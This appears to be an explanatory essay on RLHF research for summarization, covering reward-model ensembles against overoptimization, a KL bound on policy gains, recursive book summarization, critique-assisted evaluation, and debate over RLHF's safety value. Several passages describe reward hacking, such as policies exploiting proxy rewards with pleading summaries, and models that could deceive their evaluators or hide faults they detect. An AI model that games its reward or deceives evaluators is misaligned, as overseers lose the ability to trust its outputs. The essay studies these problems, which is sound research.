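The example below uses made-up scores from five reward models for an ordinary answer and a strange one to show how the methods differ. It sets λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-N.

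| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Strange answer | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

One faulty score is enough to make the strange answer win on the mean. The other two methods choose the ordinary answer.

The experiments used open models and followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers also repeated the experiments with a quarter of the labels reversed, because people, including OpenAI's labelers, disagree about 25% of the time.

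When best-of-N selected from up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods showed no overoptimization, but the mean method showed some when the labels were noisy. All three methods improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, although the paper's abstract gives 70% as the maximum.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement, so its final gold score was much lower.

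Ensembles still helped when Coste and colleagues used larger reward models or more data. Fine-tuning five copies of a pretrained model also takes much less compute than pretraining a bigger one. But ensembles protect against errors that differ between reward models, and all five copies have the same pretraining and learn from the same labels. If they all overrate summaries that plead for help, their scores agree, and neither the lowest score nor the variance reveals the mistake. Coste's team also used a gold model in place of human judges, so the experiment couldn't show whether the gold model missed preferences that people share.

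DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, but it has this problem too. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods of this kind, according to the review of earlier work in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

The earlier formulas had left open how far a team with M comparisons should let the policy move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias concluded that the distance should grow only with the logarithm of M.

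They derive this from a simplified model in which the true quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. The policy may use the comparisons to choose among the suitable answers, but may not move more than K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about quality. Its average improvement can then be no more than

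σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits, one of which comes from how far the policy moves from its starting point. A policy that moves a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ by at most σ√(2K), however good the information guiding it is. This would explain why gold scores initially rise with the square root of the KL divergence.

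The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so at best the policy can pick the highest-quality answer among those 2pM. The expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log n) above the average, which gives the second term. Moving farther than about log(pM) nats therefore brings no further benefit in this model.

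The researchers also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve an improvement of the same order, even with noisy labels. They take about √(2M) answers, compare every pair once, and have the policy favour the answers that win most often.

For OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons, the most generous assumption, p = 1, gives a limit of 11.8 nats. If only 1% of what the reward model had learned about other answers applied to a given post (p = 0.01), the limit would be 7.2 nats. The final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, somewhat exceeded the higher limit, and the overoptimized policy reached more than twenty times that limit. These figures show only the order of magnitude, because real summaries are not independent draws, p is hard to measure, and PPO uses more KL divergence than an efficient method would.

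Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than formulas with linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. It held across proxy sizes, with noisy labels, and for both best-of-N and a method that reweights the starting policy's answers by their scores. The judge was again a model, so the study does not show that the law holds when people are the judges.

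The bound also sets a ceiling on quality, which explains why a policy stops improving once it has used up the information in the comparisons. It doesn't explain why quality would then fall, because an ideal policy in the model behind the bound could stay at the ceiling indefinitely. Quality falls only if the proxy gives high scores to answers that are worse than average, as OpenAI's early reward model did with rude pleas.

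The safe distance grows slowly as comparisons are added. Ten times as many would add 2.3 nats to OpenAI's limit at p = 1 and raise the ceiling on quality by about 9%.

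## From Reddit posts to books, and the later life of the task

The main objection to the choice of task is that mistakes in the summaries were relatively easy to spot. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, summaries had at most 48 tokens, and a labeler could read even a long post in about two minutes. OpenAI's researchers worried most about AI systems whose mistakes people would struggle to see, and a method that works on short posts may fail when labelers can't check all the evidence themselves.

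Stiennon and colleagues did not dispute this, and they particularly wanted to move on to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. One approach they suggested was to train AI systems to help people evaluate quickly and accurately. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of giving a model useful feedback on work that is too long or difficult for a person to judge unaided. OpenAI tried two versions of AI-assisted evaluation in the next two years, and both still used summaries.

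### Summarizing a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarize whole books, mostly novels. A labeler needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to write a summary. The models could not take in a whole book at once, because they accepted only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

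The team solved both problems by dividing the task. A simple program cut each book into passages, preferably at chapter breaks or other gaps in the text. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained.

| Level | What the model summarized | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens from the book | 128 tokens |
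| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens |
| 2 and above | Usually up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |

An average book produced about 200 passages and 20 summaries at level 1, and the final summary usually came at level 3. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also read as many of its summaries of earlier parts at the same level as would fit. One model wrote the summaries at every level, because each step was a summarization task in the same format.

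Training followed the 2020 method, except that labelers wrote the summaries for the model to imitate. The team began with the opening passages of each book, since later steps depended on summaries the model had already written. Once the model's summaries of those passages looked reasonable, the team added the first summary at level 1, and eventually trained on the whole book.

Labelers judged each summary only against the text it summarized. At level 0 this was a page or two of the book, and at higher levels it was a set of summaries, usually written by a model. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a whole book. Labelers looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and at higher levels also for abstraction, meaning that the summary described larger developments and themes instead of listing events.

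The instructions also addressed the preference for longer summaries that had complicated the 2020 results. Labelers had to treat each summary's length as its budget, 100 tokens for a 100-token summary and 200 for a 200-token one, and choose the summary that used its budget better. Wu and colleagues found that, under this rule, length had no significant effect on quality, so they did not need to adjust their results for it.

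Labelers judged each step separately, so they could miss mistakes made in earlier steps. If a level 0 summary confused two characters, a labeler at level 1 might have no way to notice, and would rate a faithful summary of the mistake as accurate. The team would have liked labelers to consult the book when the summaries contradicted each other, but decided against it because the models could read so little text and the labelers' work would have become more complicated. Small error rates can also add up over several levels. If each of four levels preserved a certain fact 90% of the time, the fact would reach the final summary only 66% of the time.

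### How good the book summaries were

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Two labelers read each book in full, unlike the people whose judgments were used to train the models, and wrote their own summaries. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7.

The best 175-billion-parameter model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Labelers sometimes gave human summaries these scores too, but the model's average was far below the human average. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation at this size and helped less at 6 billion parameters. Ratings for whole books were much lower than for any of the separate steps, as one would expect if errors accumulated.

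Training on only the opening section of each book worked about as well as training on all the levels. This was encouraging because it meant that a model could learn from the easiest judgments and apply what it learned to the rest, but it also meant that feedback at the higher levels had achieved little. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers did not know why, but they suspected several causes, including poor input summaries that made the labels less reliable, and could not rule out a bug.

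A model's summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* scored 2 and made errors that a reader of the book could spot. The novel follows the ghost of Finn, a girl who died in a car crash and watches over her family and friends. The summary has her best friend Mo die in the crash instead, then has Mo attend a wedding two paragraphs later. It also turns Finn's brother Oz into the brother of her sister's boyfriend. The better human summary scored 6.3.

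Confusion between characters was the most frequent and serious problem labelers reported. The models also left out the main point of many books, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The models gave too much space to early chapters, handled flashbacks poorly, and often listed events with little connecting them. Nonfiction was easier, and all six nonfiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings.

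Some of these errors came from dividing the book, so better judgments of each piece might not prevent them. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. In a mystery, the model may leave out a detail from an early chapter that becomes important only at the end. It may also miss a resentment that grows between two characters through dozens of hints, each too small to include in a chapter summary.

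The models also used information memorized during pretraining. When the team replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter book, the model still wrote "Voldemort" where the text said "you-know-who". This makes results on older books hard to interpret. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, another model gave competitive answers using only OpenAI's summaries. But without being given any summary or book, the largest GPT-3 model beat the best published results on every measure except one, where it came very close. The ratings for new books are therefore more trustworthy evidence.

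The book project answered only part of the objection. Labelers who never read the book could train a model that sometimes summarized it well, and a person could trace a doubtful statement back through the levels of summaries to the original passage. But reading a novel is slow, not difficult, and OpenAI could still pay people to read the books and check the summaries. If no person could check a task, an error could pass through every level unnoticed.

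### Written examples against comparisons

The book project also tested comparisons against carefully written examples, which Stiennon's team could not afford to do. Wu and colleagues had the same trained labelers write summaries of passages from the opening of a book and compare summaries by a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Imitation alone | Which model wrote better summaries |
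|---|---|---|
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 written summaries | About equal |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | 20,000 written summaries | The one trained with comparisons, significantly |

Comparisons also took less time than writing summaries. Writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, including 2.5 to read the passage. Labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, two at a time, so one reading served three comparisons, and each comparison took 1.8 minutes on average. By these figures, the examples in the first row took about 690 hours with comparisons and 1,080 without, a saving of about a third for equal quality.

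This supports what OpenAI did in 2020 better than the Reddit experiment could. Imitation was worthwhile at first, and comparisons became the better use of a labeler's time once the model could write a decent summary. But the test covered only short passages and one model size, and about a third of the time saved came from labelers reading each passage once for three comparisons.

### Models that criticize summaries

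Another way to help people judge a summary is to show them what might be wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw. They did this because a model trained on careless judgments may learn to write answers that look good to the evaluator but contain systematic faults. An equally capable model might find those faults, and people can usually check a specific complaint more easily than they can find the fault themselves.

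The task was to answer a question about a text by summarizing one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. In one example, the model's summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. The same model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, write critiques, judge whether a critique was helpful, and rewrite the summary to fix the flaw. It was trained entirely by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

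In the main experiment, labelers had to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts (2,048 to 3,840 tokens). Half worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from a labeler doing an honest job, or from one who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor and concerned missing information, but labelers with help also found more major flaws and more inaccuracies.

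People might accept complaints that are plausible but wrong, so a higher count does not prove better judgment. The misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their writers knew what they had hidden.

| Misleading summaries | Labelers alone | Labelers with the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques that the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
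| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so labelers had not simply become easier to persuade. With the model's help, labelers were about two thirds more likely to find a hidden flaw, but they still missed more than half of the flaws. Even summaries of a few sentences can be hard to check. Without the model's help, people with the source in front of them and no time limit missed nearly three quarters of the flaws that another person had planted. However, the flaws were meant to be hard to find, and labelers were told to read only as much of the source as they needed.

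People found fewer flaws in summaries written by larger models, but the models' ability to criticize their own work improved faster with size. Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model could explain all the problems it could detect. They had the model pick the better of two summaries by estimating whether each was flawed, then had people pick by the severity of the flaws in the model's critiques. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

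On the summaries, the estimates did lead to better choices, and this gap did not shrink as models grew. The opposite was true on two artificial tasks, adding large numbers and spotting wrong answers to reading questions. The gap on summaries is more troubling for safety, because people cannot learn from critiques about a fault that the model never puts into words. Part of the gap may be harmless, since a model might, for example, recognize a careless labeler's writing style and expect a flaw without knowing what it is.

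The researchers acknowledged the same weakness that critics had found in the 2020 work, writing that their task "is not actually very hard for humans to evaluate". It took people up to about ten minutes, so help could save little time. The researchers also had no independent way to tell whether a judgment was correct, and relied on labelers who made mistakes. For later work, they suggested programming, mathematics, riddles and questions about whole books, where some answers are more objectively right.

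### Safety research or a better product

Some of the people who had developed the method went on to apply it to OpenAI's products instead of studying harder oversight problems. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano wrote that they began this work after the 2020 paper had polished the method until it seemed ready for production. OpenAI next used the method to train InstructGPT and WebGPT, a model that answers questions with the help of web searches. The research led to both the book project and models that customers would pay for, and people concerned about AI risk disagree about whether it was good for safety.

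Christiano argued that harder problems are difficult to work on until someone has built the basic solution, and that building it shows where it really fails, whereas arguments about its failures leave great uncertainty. He did not claim the basic method would be safe for much more capable systems. He said he expected simple versions to run into trouble because the consequences of an action are hard to judge.

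He also responded to the criticism that useful AI attracts investment and so brings dangerous AI closer. He thought that human feedback mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method once it became profitable. He estimated his own effect on AI progress between 2017 and 2020 at a few tenths of a percent, or a few days, and called this a wild guess.

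One critic in the comments thought this greatly understated the effect. He argued that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its release had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and brought human-level AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano estimated that the release had brought it one to four weeks closer. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to a better underlying model and a free chat window that showed the public what language models could already do.

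Much of this disagreement depends on whether training a model to imitate good conversations would have produced an equally successful product. The critic thought good conversations were harder to collect and gave a company less control over what the model said. As evidence, he pointed to the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which outsiders believed had been built without reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Christiano cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and the other with PPO, that showed a real but modest benefit from PPO.

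The summarization experiments give the critic some support. In OpenAI's test on book passages, once there were enough comparisons and carefully written examples, comparisons improved the model more than the same number of examples. The experiments don't show how much this would matter for a chatbot, and they cannot show when another company would have developed the method. Both sides' estimates in weeks are guesses.

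A critic also objected to the argument that others would have done the work anyway. If that was true, the critic said, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if it was not, they had sped up dangerous progress. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the harm of speed against the benefit of starting earlier on the next problem. He added that holding the method back would make people underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be more abrupt when they caught up. Another commenter asked why people could not use the delay to agree not to rush.

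Other critics doubted that the method made models safer at all. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the objection that the method rewards whatever makes a person press "approve", even if that means deceiving them, and gives the robot hand of 2017 as an example. One commenter preferred to give a suitable context to a model that only predicts text. He argued that such a model's behaviour stays close to what occurs in the world, and that reinforcement learning removes that reassurance. Christiano answered that most of the differences people complained about already appear when a model learns to imitate human demonstrations, and he did not see why imitating those should be less safe than imitating the internet.

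He accepted that the method can produce models whose behaviour only looks good, but thought this made the problem easier to study. Researchers can deliberately train a model with a weak evaluator, then have a stronger one check what it learned. The work on summaries provides modest examples. The book project compared judgments of parts with judgments by people who had read the whole book, and the work on critiques measured how many planted flaws people missed. Neither tested the most serious worry, a model that has learned to deceive its evaluators.

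### How the task aged

By 2022, fine-tuning on the standard news datasets was no longer the best way to train a summarizer. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave an article to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with a one-line request to summarize it in a certain number of sentences. They compared its summaries with those of BRIO, which was fine-tuned on the standard datasets and had the best published scores, and T0, which was fine-tuned on many tasks, including those datasets.

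To avoid articles the models might have seen in training, the researchers used 100 recent ones from CNN and 100 from the BBC. They recruited 60 people for each set, and three people chose the best and worst summaries of each article. Unlike OpenAI's labelers, these people received no definition of a good summary and chose what they would like to see when browsing the web.

Human raters overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although these scored about seven points lower on ROUGE-L than those of the fine-tuned systems. Earlier work had found ROUGE unreliable for small differences, but researchers had considered a gap of five points or more a fair sign of what people would prefer. Newer metrics that do not need a reference summary also failed to reflect this preference. For an article about mortgages, the fine-tuned system BRIO largely copied sentences with exact rates and dates, while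 GPT-3 gave no figures but explained that the central bank was raising interest rates to control inflation.

Longer summaries may have helped GPT-3, as they had helped OpenAI's models in 2020. Its summaries of CNN articles averaged about 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0. BRIO's training data also complicated the BBC comparison, because it used the first sentence of each article as the summary and removed that sentence from the text. About 30% of BRIO's BBC summaries were so poor that Goyal and colleagues replaced them with better ones from the same system.

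Human judgments still played a part in training text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, according to a comment under Christiano's post that cites OpenAI's list of models. Its training included summarization among many other tasks. But GPT-3 no longer needed a large collection of news articles with reference summaries. In 2020, labelers had already rated the CNN/DM reference summaries below the first three sentences of the article.

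The TL;DR dataset has stayed in use longer, but researchers now use it mainly to compare training methods, as in the tests of DPO and Karouzos and colleagues' 2026 study of transfer to news. Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and relied on language models for much of the judging.

TL;DR is now of little use for measuring how well a model can summarize. In the 2026 study, Llama 3.1 8B won 90% of its comparisons with the Reddit references after imitation and DPO, which leaves little room to distinguish one strong system from another. An earlier estimate put a perfect system at about 84% with OpenAI's labelers, so the 90% reflects a different judge as well as a better model.

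Comparing two methods directly avoids this ceiling, and TL;DR is still convenient for that. The human comparisons from 2020 are public, the summaries are short enough to generate with little compute, and researchers can check new results against years of earlier ones. Short summaries were a poor test of oversight because they are easy to check, but that ease is useful to someone who only wants to know whether a training algorithm works.
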